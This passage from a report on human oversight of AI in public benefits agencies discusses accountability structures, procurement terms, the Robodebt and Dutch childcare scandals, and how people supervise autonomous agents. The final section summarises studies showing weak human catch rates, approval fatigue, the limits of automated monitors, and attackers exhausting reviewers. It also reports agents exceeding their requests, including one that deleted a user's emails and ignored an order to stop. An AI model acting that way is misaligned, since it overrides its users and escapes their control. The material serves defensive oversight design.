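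- The first line does the work and owns the risks that come with it. It consists of the caseworkers and the director of benefits.
- The second line sets rules for controlling risk and challenges the first. It consists of the analyst and the compliance officer.
- The third line is internal audit. It examines whether the other two do what they claim, and reports to the head of the agency.

The model makes it easy to see when people check their own work. The analyst, for example, advises the director on the threshold and later audits the resulting precision, so if her advice was bad, she has to report her own mistake. An internal auditor can guard against this by having someone else reinvestigate 30 of the 300 audited flags, which takes one working day at 15 minutes each.

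The best-known criticism comes from the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated the banks after the financial crisis and the Libor scandal. It concluded in 2013 that the three lines had given banks a false sense of security and blurred responsibility. Much of the checking had become box-ticking, and staff in risk and compliance often lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. At a benefits agency, a compliance officer three grades below the director would have similar difficulty challenging the director.

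The second and third lines often work from reports that the first line wrote, which won't include faults the first line missed. If each line misses 30% of serious faults and their mistakes are independent, only 0.3³ = 2.7% of faults will get past all three. That share could rise to as much as 30% if the later lines rely on the first line's reports, no matter how many people sign. The analyst should therefore take her samples directly from the claims, and the auditor should open some files herself.

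The Institute of Internal Auditors, the professional body that promotes the model, revised it in 2020. It dropped the word "defence" from the name and allowed the first two lines to overlap, but still requires internal audit to be independent of management. The revised model is more realistic for small agencies, but it doesn't specify who can stop a system when a problem arises, so I would use it to check a plan for dividing the work rather than to write one.

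### Two examples of duties on paper

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a short guidance document for state government staff who want to use AI, requires them to write down what a person must review, who may review it, and who gives final approval. Logging the reviews and auditing the log are optional. For many uses, signing a document or closing a ticket is enough evidence of review.

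The reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that." Relying on this statement alone is sensible for an internal memo, where a log would take longer than the review. The statement makes it hard to treat approval as a formality, but a caseworker who doesn't realise she is reviewing carelessly could also make it. If she kept no log, nobody could later find out which files she had opened. State of Oregon guidance calls for more detailed requirements for higher-risk uses. For a system that leads to repayment demands, these requirements should include a log.

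The guidance also allows sampling for repetitive work, such as using software to convert scanned pages into text, but gives no sample size. If 1% of pages contain a serious error, a sample of 50 pages has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. A reviewer needs to check about 300 pages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) divides responsibility for the audit agency's own use of AI among three bodies. An AI Council reviews proposed uses and recommends whether to expand, change or end them. A technology and data board, under an executive committee, makes the decision. The chief technology officer, who co-chairs the council, will report to the board every year on what GAO has achieved and learned.

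According to the strategy, GAO still has to develop ways to track the costs and benefits of each AI use, and thresholds for evaluating its AI uses as a whole. GAO rates itself at the lowest of three maturity levels for data and infrastructure, and at the middle level for everything else, including governance and monitoring.

The council and the board "will consider" suspending or terminating systems that miss their thresholds, which is weaker than a duty to suspend them. The strategy names nobody who can act between meetings. The council also suggests new uses, so, like an American chief AI officer, it both promotes AI and oversees it. A strategy does not have to contain operating procedures, and GAO plans to review this one at least once a year, but an agency that copied the structure would still have to write a procedure for stopping a system.

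### What to secure from the vendor

Some of the work depends on the vendor, who may refuse to do anything the contract does not require. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-22, sets out terms for US federal contracts. The terms apply to contracts that agencies put out for bids from 30 September 2025 and to existing contracts that agencies renew or extend after that date. An oversight team needs at least four things, and M-25-22 covers some of them better than others.

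| The agency needs | What M-25-22 provides | What the example agency could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | No express clause | A daily copy of each claim's result, with its claim number, score, input data and software version |
| Notice of changes | Agencies should consider requiring notice of new AI features | 30 days' notice of a new version, or same-day notice of an urgent security repair |
| Test access | The vendor must give the agency the access and time to evaluate the system, or run tests under close supervision | Permission to run its own test claims at any time, and to share the results with other agencies |
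| A right to suspend | No express clause, though agencies may require a return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly | Suspension at once, without having to prove a breach of contract |

Storage space is a weak reason for a vendor to object to keeping logs. The example agency handles 520,000 claims a year, and at 10 kilobytes each their records would fill about 5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A more reasonable objection is that the scores reveal how the product works, but the contract can limit who sees them. The agency should keep the logs on its own computers, so that it still has them if the vendor goes bankrupt or the two have a dispute.

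Notice of changes matters because an audit can miss a drop in precision caused by an unannounced update. Suppose the vendor installs a worse version halfway through a four-week audit period, and precision drops from 48% to 40%. Precision in the sample will then average about 44%, and an audit of 300 flags usually won't detect a drop that small. If the analyst knows the date of the update, she can audit the new version separately.

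Vendors also add features that agencies did not request. When the US General Services Administration (GSA) bought software to track building maintenance, the vendor included a chatbot that GSA had not required, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies. The sample was not representative, so the cases illustrate what can go wrong but not how often.

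Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they could not require a vendor to test a generative AI system after the award in order to improve it. They wanted the system to help communities plan for natural disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so they used an existing one, which limited the AI terms they could add. Another FEMA team could not share the output of a damage-assessment system with federal and state partners because the team had not secured the necessary data rights.

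A right to test is of little use if the contract does not define good performance. To move fast, the Defense Department funded early work on Maven, a military system that analyses images to find potential targets, without well-defined requirements. The officials in charge then could not hold vendors accountable for what they delivered each week, and they are now adding performance requirements to later contracts. The example agency could require a precision of at least 45% and a recall of at least 75%, measured by its own audits. Vought requires agencies to use test data they have defined themselves, and says the vendor should not have access to that data.

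A contract that lets the agency suspend the system also needs to say what the agency pays during a suspension. If it has to pay the full fee, its managers have a reason to keep a faulty system running. The contract could stop the fee until the system passes a new test, but still require the vendor to run it in the background so that the analyst can test it. Minimum spending requirements would also make it expensive to stop, and Vought encourages agencies to favour vendors that don't impose them.

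A small agency may not have the bargaining power to get all this. It can borrow wording from others, such as the optional AI clauses in ClauseBank, an Australian government collection mentioned in Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. GSA is supposed to run a similar collection for US agencies. But GAO found that the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and GSA itself, did not systematically record what they had learned from buying AI, though all four agreed to start.

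If the vendor still refuses a right to suspend, the example agency can protect itself by sending the letters from its own software. The vendor's system may then keep flagging claims, but the agency can ignore the flags.

### The duties at the example agency

The example agency oversees only one AI system, so it doesn't need a central office. The compliance officer can provide the independent check, and the director of benefits signs to accept the risk after a manager from another programme has reviewed the assessment.

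The analyst does the work or makes the decision in six of the 14 rows below, so her absence is a serious risk. The compliance officer can suspend the system in her absence, but two people must agree to restart it. The agency should therefore train a second analyst to stand in for her. The internal auditor is not a suitable substitute, because she would later have to audit her own decision.

| Duty | Who does it | Who decides | Who is told | How often |
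|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check flagged claims | Caseworkers | The caseworker who has the claim | Senior caseworker, if several errors look alike | Daily |
| Hold back letters | Print room | Senior caseworker | Analyst and director of benefits | On the day a problem appears |
| Re-run old claims with known answers | Analyst | Analyst, on whether to question the provider | Provider, if the results change | Weekly |
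| Audit 300 flags and a sample of unflagged claims | Experienced caseworkers | Analyst, using the fixed trigger | Director and compliance officer | Every four weeks |
| Review complaints and successful appeals | Compliance officer | Compliance officer, on which claims to reopen | Analyst and senior caseworker | Monthly |
| Practise working without the system | A few caseworkers in turn | Senior caseworker | Analyst | Monthly |
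| Compare error rates between groups | Analyst | Compliance officer, on whether to investigate | Director | Every three months |
| Test a new version | Analyst | Analyst, on whether to accept it | Director, caseworkers and provider | Whenever the provider announces one |
| Change the threshold | Provider's engineers | Director, on the analyst's advice | Caseworkers and compliance officer | When the balance of errors is no longer acceptable |
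| Suspend the system | Provider's engineers, or the agency's IT staff | Analyst, or the compliance officer if she is away | Caseworkers, director and provider | When a trigger goes off, or on other evidence of serious harm |
| Restart the system | Provider's engineers | Analyst and compliance officer together | Caseworkers, director and head of the agency | After the repaired system passes its tests |
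| Assess and accept the risk | Director's staff, with a reviewer from another programme | Director | Head of the agency | Yearly, and after any major change |
| Audit the oversight itself | Internal auditor | Head of the agency, on what to change | Director, analyst and compliance officer | Yearly |
| Retire the system | Director's staff and the provider | Head of the agency | All staff who use it, and claimants with open cases | When repair costs more than the system is worth |

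## How well have agencies done it, and who answered when it failed?

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI, and had to stop using any system that did not meet them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is an early report on the results, for which reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and read the inventories of AI uses that agencies must publish.

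### The American deadline of April 2026

| Agency | What it said or published | What was still missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All practices in place, and any use that fell short paused or ended | Little to test: it lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details |
| NASA | Proper safeguards for its one high-impact use | Monitoring rules and an independent review |
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Compliance for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and four withdrawn | Evidence of how well the practices work |
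| State | One high-impact use retired, two kept | Any information on appeals for those two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | A records system reclassified as not high-impact | Some of the practices for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Two Microsoft Copilot tools reclassified as not high-impact | A reply to the reporters |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No reply and no updated inventory | Any public sign of compliance |

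NASA's entry is a reason not to take the word "compliant" at face value. A spokesperson said the proper safeguards were in place, but the agency's own inventory listed its monitoring rules as unfinished.

VA had by far the most to do of the agencies that claimed full compliance. In September 2025 GAO reported that the department had difficulty complying with federal AI policy and hiring AI staff. By April it had filled in nine fields for each of the 90 uses, a total of 810 entries. The tools include aids for reading colonoscopies and breast exams. VA moved the other four uses back to the stage before deployment or retired them. This is how the rule is supposed to work, and some evidence that the deadline changed what agencies did. But an inventory entry shows only that a practice exists. It doesn't show how many growths the colonoscopy tool misses, or how many of those the doctor then finds,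 which would matter more to a patient.

Reclassifying a system is much less work than complying, because the agency no longer has to follow any of the seven practices. This isn't necessarily evasion, since an agency can reasonably say that Copilot, a general office assistant, does not decide anybody's rights. But the inventory shows only the new label, so readers have to take the agency's word that the change was justified.

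Agencies rarely used waivers, the official way to skip a required practice. FedScoop describes one for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department waived the tool's independent review, although it also classed the tool as not high-impact, which meant that no waiver was needed. Agencies may have used few waivers because they found the practices manageable, or because they preferred to reclassify tools as not high-impact, which takes less paperwork.

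The late agencies had ample notice. They had a year to meet this memorandum, and had been expected to follow similar practices under its predecessor since March 2024. Homeland Security had a better excuse than most, because a partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days. There had been earlier signs of trouble. Agencies had to publish compliance plans by 30 September 2025, but FedScoop found only about 20 when it looked, and agencies' progress on high-impact uses varied widely.

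### Does a human reviewer take a system out of the high-impact class?

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has published an updated inventory since April, and critics object that it leaves some tools out of the high-impact class. Froude (2026) writes in an opinion piece, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, that DHS excluded several tools of types the memorandum presumes to be high-impact, reasoning that it does not fully rely on their output. She works for Democracy Forward, a legal group that often sues the Trump administration.

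Her main example is a surveillance tower made by the defence company Anduril. The tower scans the border, estimates whether a moving object is a person, and alerts border agents. According to DHS, it "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". On this view, the agents make every decision that matters.

Froude replies that people cannot forget an AI output once they have seen it, so it influences whatever they do next. Froude adds that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

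Each side can cite the memorandum. Vought writes that a "high-impact determination is possible whether there is or is not human oversight", and that risks can arise even if the AI merely informs a decision. DHS therefore can't exclude a tool from the high-impact category just because a person looks at the output. But AI is high-impact only if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects, and according to a footnote, AI can be part of a sensitive process without meeting that test. The list of uses presumed to be high-impact also covers only AI that serves as a principal basis, so an agency that denies its tool plays that role can argue that the presumption never applied.

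The psychological reply is too broad, because almost any information influences the person who reads it. If influence were enough, the words "principal basis" would add nothing. The argument from dependence is stronger. An alert may well be the only reason agents drive to a particular spot, so it is a principal basis for going there. It is usually not the principal basis for an arrest, which depends on what the agents find. The main disagreement is whether a visit from armed agents itself has a significant effect on someone's rights. Froude thinks it can, and DHS's published reason does not address the question.

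She overgeneralizes when she writes that DHS has declined to classify its AI tools for immigration enforcement as high-impact. FedScoop describes Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs agents take, as one of the department's high-impact uses.

DHS could narrow the dispute by publishing how often agents dismiss an alert after looking at the camera image. The claim of independent judgement is plausible if they dismiss half of the alerts, but if they drive out to nearly all of them, the tower's alerts determine where they go. The memorandum requires agencies to publish a summary of each decision to exclude a presumed use, but not figures of this kind.

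### Ten projects at the Defense Department

M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, so the Defense Department mostly follows its own guidance: ethical principles from 2020, a 2021 memo with six "Responsible AI" tenets, and a 2022 plan with 64 tasks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the department has applied this guidance. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

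EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three of the ten respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while the other seven said someone would. Six had identified risks in operational use, and four said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets.

GAO's ten cases are a tiny sample of the 378 AI uses the department had reported by February 2026, and GAO warns that they cannot show how common a problem is. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The answers date from the summer of 2025, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that some of the projects were at an early stage, so a "don't know" may since have become a "yes".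 A "don't know" is still worrying. If the person who speaks for a project doesn't know whether anybody will monitor it, probably nobody has the job yet, and an agency needs to arrange access to logs and the right to test before it signs a contract.

The Responsible AI Division, the central office that should help, had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026, or one person for every 126 reported uses. That ratio slightly overstates the division's workload, because the military services and agencies are supposed to apply the guidance themselves, with the division's support. But 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were still unfinished in April 2026, four years after it came out.

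A council where parts of the department discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that officials in four parts of the department had difficulties during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. The division had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. GAO noted that the council had no charter stating its purpose or how often it should meet, so the lapse broke no rule.

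The office has also moved down the hierarchy. Until August 2025, the chief digital and AI officer reported to the deputy secretary. The officer now reports to the official in charge of research and engineering, whose job is to develop new technology. The Responsible AI Division must both speed up adoption and test whether systems deserve trust, the same conflict American chief AI officers face.

The department agreed to write a charter and deal with the staff shortage. According to KJZZ, it had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the report came out. A worse sign is that GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI, including one to define who is responsible for what.

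### "Untenable" at the Agriculture Department

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that, after cuts to staff and contractors, the department no longer had the resources to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He said AI tools would have to do the work and report back.

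Rojas wanted AI agents to have minimal access and a minimal role. He would let them run without a person only where an agency had a good risk management framework, had analysed its networks, and had a well-built buffer zone between its internal network and the outside world. Staff would monitor the networks and the tools continuously. He also called for more regulation of AI. He was speaking as a security specialist, and nothing in the article suggests that the department has adopted his view as policy. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans in the loop.

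His safeguards suit the work he knows. Network monitoring can reveal that an agent has opened a database it shouldn't use, but not that an agent using the right database has wrongly refused a farmer a loan. Somebody has to review the farmer's case, or at least a sample of such cases, to find that kind of error.

Rojas is right that requiring review in a policy document will not end the staff shortage, and he at least says openly that the old procedure has stopped working. An agency that keeps the procedure on paper but lets its reviews get shorter has made the same choice without telling anyone.

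### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. It used fixed rules written by people and no machine learning, so M-25-21 would not have counted it as AI. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023.

The software compared the income people reported to the benefits office each fortnight with the annual income their employers reported to the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, the scheme often spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, and claimed benefits for the other half, when she had no work. Averaging gave her an income of A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have hidden A$1,000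 in every fortnight for which she had truthfully reported no income.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers dealt with about 20,000 such mismatches a year by hand and could ask employers for the missing details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find old payslips and prove that they owed nothing. At the scheme's peak, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week.

The software worked as designed, so an audit that compared its output with the averaging rule would have found hardly any errors. Only a comparison with payslips could have shown that the debts were wrong. The scheme was also unlawful, as several people told the government, because an average does not prove what somebody earned in a particular fortnight.

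| When | Who warned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the Department of Social Services | Cabinet approved the scheme without learning of the legal problem |
| Early 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, in a message to the head of her department | The department went on averaging |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals | The department did not appeal, and did not apply his ruling to other cases |
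| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, an outside law firm | The Department of Social Services left the advice as a draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser | The government stopped relying on averaging alone within two months |

Taylor could see the fault because she knew how the work used to be done, but she had no power to stop the scheme. The ministers and the heads of the two departments had that power. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. He rejects the finding. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department in charge of the scheme until 2017, did nothing of substance when she was exposed to information about its illegality.

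The budget already included large savings from the scheme, so stopping it would have left a shortfall. Losing in the tribunal cost very little. If 1% of the roughly 8,000 people who get a wrong demand from the example agency each year appealed and won, the agency would cancel about 80 debts and keep the rest. Because Carney's tribunal did not normally publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not easily find out that they had the same defence.

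The recipients bore most of the harm. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government repaid what it had collected and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

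Consequences for officials came late, in 2024, when the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants had broken the code of conduct 97 times in total. It named two, Campbell and her successor Renée Leon, who ran the department when the scheme ended. Both had left the public service, so they could no longer receive the heaviest sanctions. No minister faced a comparable disciplinary process.

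### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The outcome was similar in the Netherlands, even though people took part at every stage and the software did learn from data. The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. For years it took an all-or-nothing approach, so a parent who had failed to pay a few hundred euros of her own share of the costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often more than €10,000.

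The parliamentary committee that investigated the affair found in its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It held the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts responsible.

A risk model introduced in 2013 helped to select the victims by scoring applications, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model took into account whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and that this was discriminatory and unlawful. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the staff who did the checks were not told why an application had scored high, so they had no reasons to assess or dispute.

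A fair model would have helped only partly, because anyone it selected would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule. People also made some of the worst selections without the model. When the fraud team suspected a childminding agency, it stopped the benefits of all the parents who used that agency, assuming that about 80% of them were cheating. In the best-known case, CAF 11, some 300 families lost their benefits. Even if the assumption had been right, about 60 of those families would have been innocent.

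The parents and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, complained from 2014 onwards. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax administration, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly in CAF 11 and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament did not learn of the memo until 2020. The national ombudsman also recommended compensation in 2017. (In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the victims.)

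Managers could have acted on that advice, and ministers could have changed the policy. The highest administrative court could also have ended the all-or-nothing approach earlier. For years it ruled that the law required this approach, but in October 2019 it decided that the same law allowed the tax administration to reclaim a proportionate amount.

The delay was partly political. In 2013 the news that Bulgarian gangs had been defrauding the benefits system caused an outcry, and parliament demanded a tough response. The tax administration's anti-fraud work also had to recover enough money to pay for itself, so leniency counted as a loss. Each institution could also hold another responsible. Officials said they were applying the law, the court accepted their strict reading of it, and ministers relied on incomplete information from officials.

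The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. Many had already lost their savings, homes or jobs. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte also led the next government. Also that January, prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration. The data protection authority later fined it €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, which it paid with public money to another part of the state.

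### Does the nearest person take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts nevertheless put much of the blame on the operators.

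A later crash fits the argument well. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish's claim fits Robodebt and the Dutch scandal less well, and in both cases it fails as a prediction of whom an inquiry will blame. The official inquiries blamed ministers, senior officials and whole institutions, most of which had plenty of control. They did not single out the caseworkers, who were the nearest operators.

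It fits the years before the inquiries better, provided it is extended to people outside the organisation. The Australian government told recipients that they had misreported their income, and the Dutch tax administration treated parents as fraudsters. These people had even less control than an operator, and while they were blamed, nobody had to question the system. Frontline staff in Australia also faced some of the anger, because they had to defend debts to callers while doubting that the money was owed.

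The difference from Elish's cases probably comes from the kind of failure. A crash happens in seconds with one person at the controls, while a benefits scheme goes wrong over years in hundreds of thousands of letters, which no single caseworker could have caused. Both scandals were also large enough to prompt an inquiry that could demand internal documents. Without the memos from 2014 and 2017, senior officials could have said more convincingly that nobody had warned them. Most failures are smaller and never get such an inquiry, so the two scandals may make holding senior people to account look easier than it is.

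A caseworker at the example agency is easier to blame than the Australian staff were, because she must approve each repayment letter and the log records her name. If she had nine minutes for a file that needed 15, the log should record that too. Otherwise it helps shift blame to overseers, as Green warns.

The agency could also keep a register of written warnings. Whoever has the power to stop the system would have to answer each one in writing, say within ten working days, with a copy to the internal auditor. That person could still give the wrong answer, but if a director left unwelcome legal advice in draft or ignored a memo, the auditor would notice that a reply was overdue.

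## What changes when the system acts by itself?

In the example agency's present system, a caseworker must approve each repayment letter before it goes out. Suppose the agency replaces that system with 200 AI agents that handle claims from start to finish. An agent reads the form, looks up the claimant's wages, emails the employer if something is missing, and then approves, raises or cuts the payment, with little or no human approval of each step. Each agent takes about 50 actions per claim and finishes one claim an hour, so the 200 agents need 50 hours for the week's 10,000 claims.

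An agent that takes 50 actions to process a claim can make a mistake in any of them. If it gets each action right 99% of the time, it will complete about 60% of claims (0.99⁵⁰) without an error, although some errors will be harmless and the agent may correct others itself.

The agents' actions also reach outside the agency. A caseworker can restore a payment the next day, but she can't unsend an email that made an employer suspicious of one of his staff.

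The 200 copies of the agent also share their faults. If one misreads an unusual wage format, the others will probably misread it wherever it occurs, whereas a caseworker who makes the same mistake gets only her own cases wrong. If the copies start work at 5 p.m. on Friday, they finish at 7 p.m. on Sunday. That format now puts 60 people a week under suspicion, and all 60 could have their payments reduced before the first caseworker returns on Monday.

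### Why nobody can check every action

The 200 agents take 50 actions an hour each, or 10,000 in total. If a person needs 30 seconds to check one, an hour of the agents' work takes

10,000 × 30 seconds = 83 staff hours.

That comes to 4,167 hours for the whole week, or 139 people with 30 hours available each, compared with the 8.3 people the agency now needs to review its flags. The estimate of 139 is low, because 30 seconds is barely enough time to open a payslip.

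### How people supervise agents in practice

Programmers were the first to use agents widely, so most of the evidence is about them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use Claude Code, the AI company's agent for writing software. Users must approve each action unless they switch to automatic approval. New users approved every action automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and people who had used the agent for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (single stretches of work), compared with 5% for new users.

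Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but now do so by watching it and stepping in when necessary. The figures are consistent with this conclusion but do not prove it. About 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks, as Anthropic concedes, and nobody counted the errors they missed.

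Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm, which replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

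Anthropic published these results to explain why the automated check would become the default, so it had an interest in them. The testers weren't risking their own projects and may have clicked faster than they would at work. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The decline during sessions is easier to believe, because it resembles what Mackworth found with his pointer in the 1940s.

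Independent studies have found higher but still not reassuring catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked |
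|---|---|
| The participant approved or refused every action | 59.6% |
| A model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant | 53.9% |
| The participant set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 39.6% |

Participants who could set rules mostly avoided deciding, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

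Some of these approvals were reasonable. In the first group, 30 of 34 people allowed an unrequested call to the airport, which posed little danger. Yan assigned the last recruits to the third group without randomising. Eighteen actions are too few to tire anybody, so the first group's result is probably close to the best that requiring approval for every action can achieve.

Experts miss errors as well. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the study of 36 people and a coding agent mentioned earlier. The programmers corrected a hidden fault, which passed the automatic checks, in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Experience with agents made no measurable difference, but skill in the programming language did.

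A visible failure made the programmers more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but an agency that plants errors to keep its reviewers alert would probably have to plant them often.

Results from real work are no better. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which one person worked with a team of agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors.

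### What can replace a check of every action

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews in which developers described four ways to supervise an agent: setting limits beforehand, planning the work with it, watching it, and reviewing the result. An agency can build five controls from these.

| Control | At the example agency | What it misses | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | Agents can read wage records but can't change bank details | Wrong decisions about files the agents are allowed to use | Decide what access the work requires |
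| Approval of selected steps | A caseworker approves every cut in a payment | Harm from steps that nobody thought to list | Judge the claim from the original documents |
| Automated monitor | A second AI system checks each action and holds suspicious ones | Errors that look normal to both systems | Investigate what the monitor holds |
| Audit of a sample | Experienced caseworkers reinvestigate 300 finished claims | Rare faults, and harm done since the last audit | Establish the correct answers |
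| Halt of all copies | One command blocks every agent's account | Harm already done | Decide to halt, and sort out half-finished claims |

### Limits and approvals

Telling an agent not to do something does not prevent it. In a case Yan recounts, a safety researcher told an agent to ask before acting, but it began deleting emails from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Limits therefore have to be built into the software that carries out the action. If the payment system rejects any change of bank details from an agent's account, the agent can't make that change, however it interprets its instructions.

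The agency can also limit how many payments the agents cut each hour. If they cut about as many as the old system flagged, they will make about 20 cuts an hour (1,000 in 50 hours). A limit of 40 an hour would stop them soon after a fault began to affect everybody. It would not detect the wage-format fault, which adds only about one wrong cut an hour.

Asking for approval only at consequential or irreversible steps saves much work. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the example agency would have 80 irreversible actions an hour to approve. The agency's actual share would probably be higher, because nearly half of the actions Anthropic studied were software work, which people can often undo.

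If caseworkers had to approve every payment cut, the agency would save no review time. At 15 minutes for each of the 20 cuts an hour, they would need 250 hours a week, the same as the agency now spends reviewing flags. The agents would save time on the other 9,000 claims, but caseworkers would need as long as before to decide carefully whether to cut somebody's payment.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the major agent platforms now let an agent pause before a consequential action, show a person the relevant information, and continue only after a recorded decision. Amazon's version also lets the person change the details of the action, so a caseworker could correct the size of a deduction instead of just accepting or rejecting it.

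The same document names approval fatigue as a weakness and mentions that attackers might wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. A caseworker should therefore see the payslip itself, not only the agent's description of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly argues that a human in the loop helps only if she can see for herself what is happening in it.

Because attention is limited, asking for more approvals can make an agency less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) demonstrates this in a model of a reviewer who tires, without testing real people. Anthropic's catch rates give a rough idea of the effect. Imagine 200 actions that include four dangerous ones, spread evenly. A reviewer who has to approve all 200 catches 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 and 5% after that, so on average she stops

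0.17 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.32 of the four.

If she sees only 50 actions, including three of the four, she stops 3 × 0.17 = 0.51 of them on average, even though the fourth goes through unseen.

Approving plans may be a better use of an overseer's time than approving single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests for a single action but 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Many of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but users do seem to read the plans.

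### Monitors that refer cases to people

An automated monitor doesn't tire, so it can check all 10,000 actions. Suppose ten are harmful, and the monitor catches nine of them but also holds 1% of the harmless actions. Caseworkers then receive about 109 cases an hour, nine of them harmful. Reviewing all 109 at five minutes each takes about nine staff hours instead of 83.

The caseworkers may still release the wrong cases. In Yan's second group, the model had referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, so a person had approved every one that went ahead. If the caseworkers also approved 46% of the harmful actions they saw, four of the nine would go through. The agency can reduce this risk by cancelling a held action unless a caseworker finds support for it in the claimant's file. That default is safe when the held action is a cut in payments, but not when it is a first payment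 to somebody with no other income.

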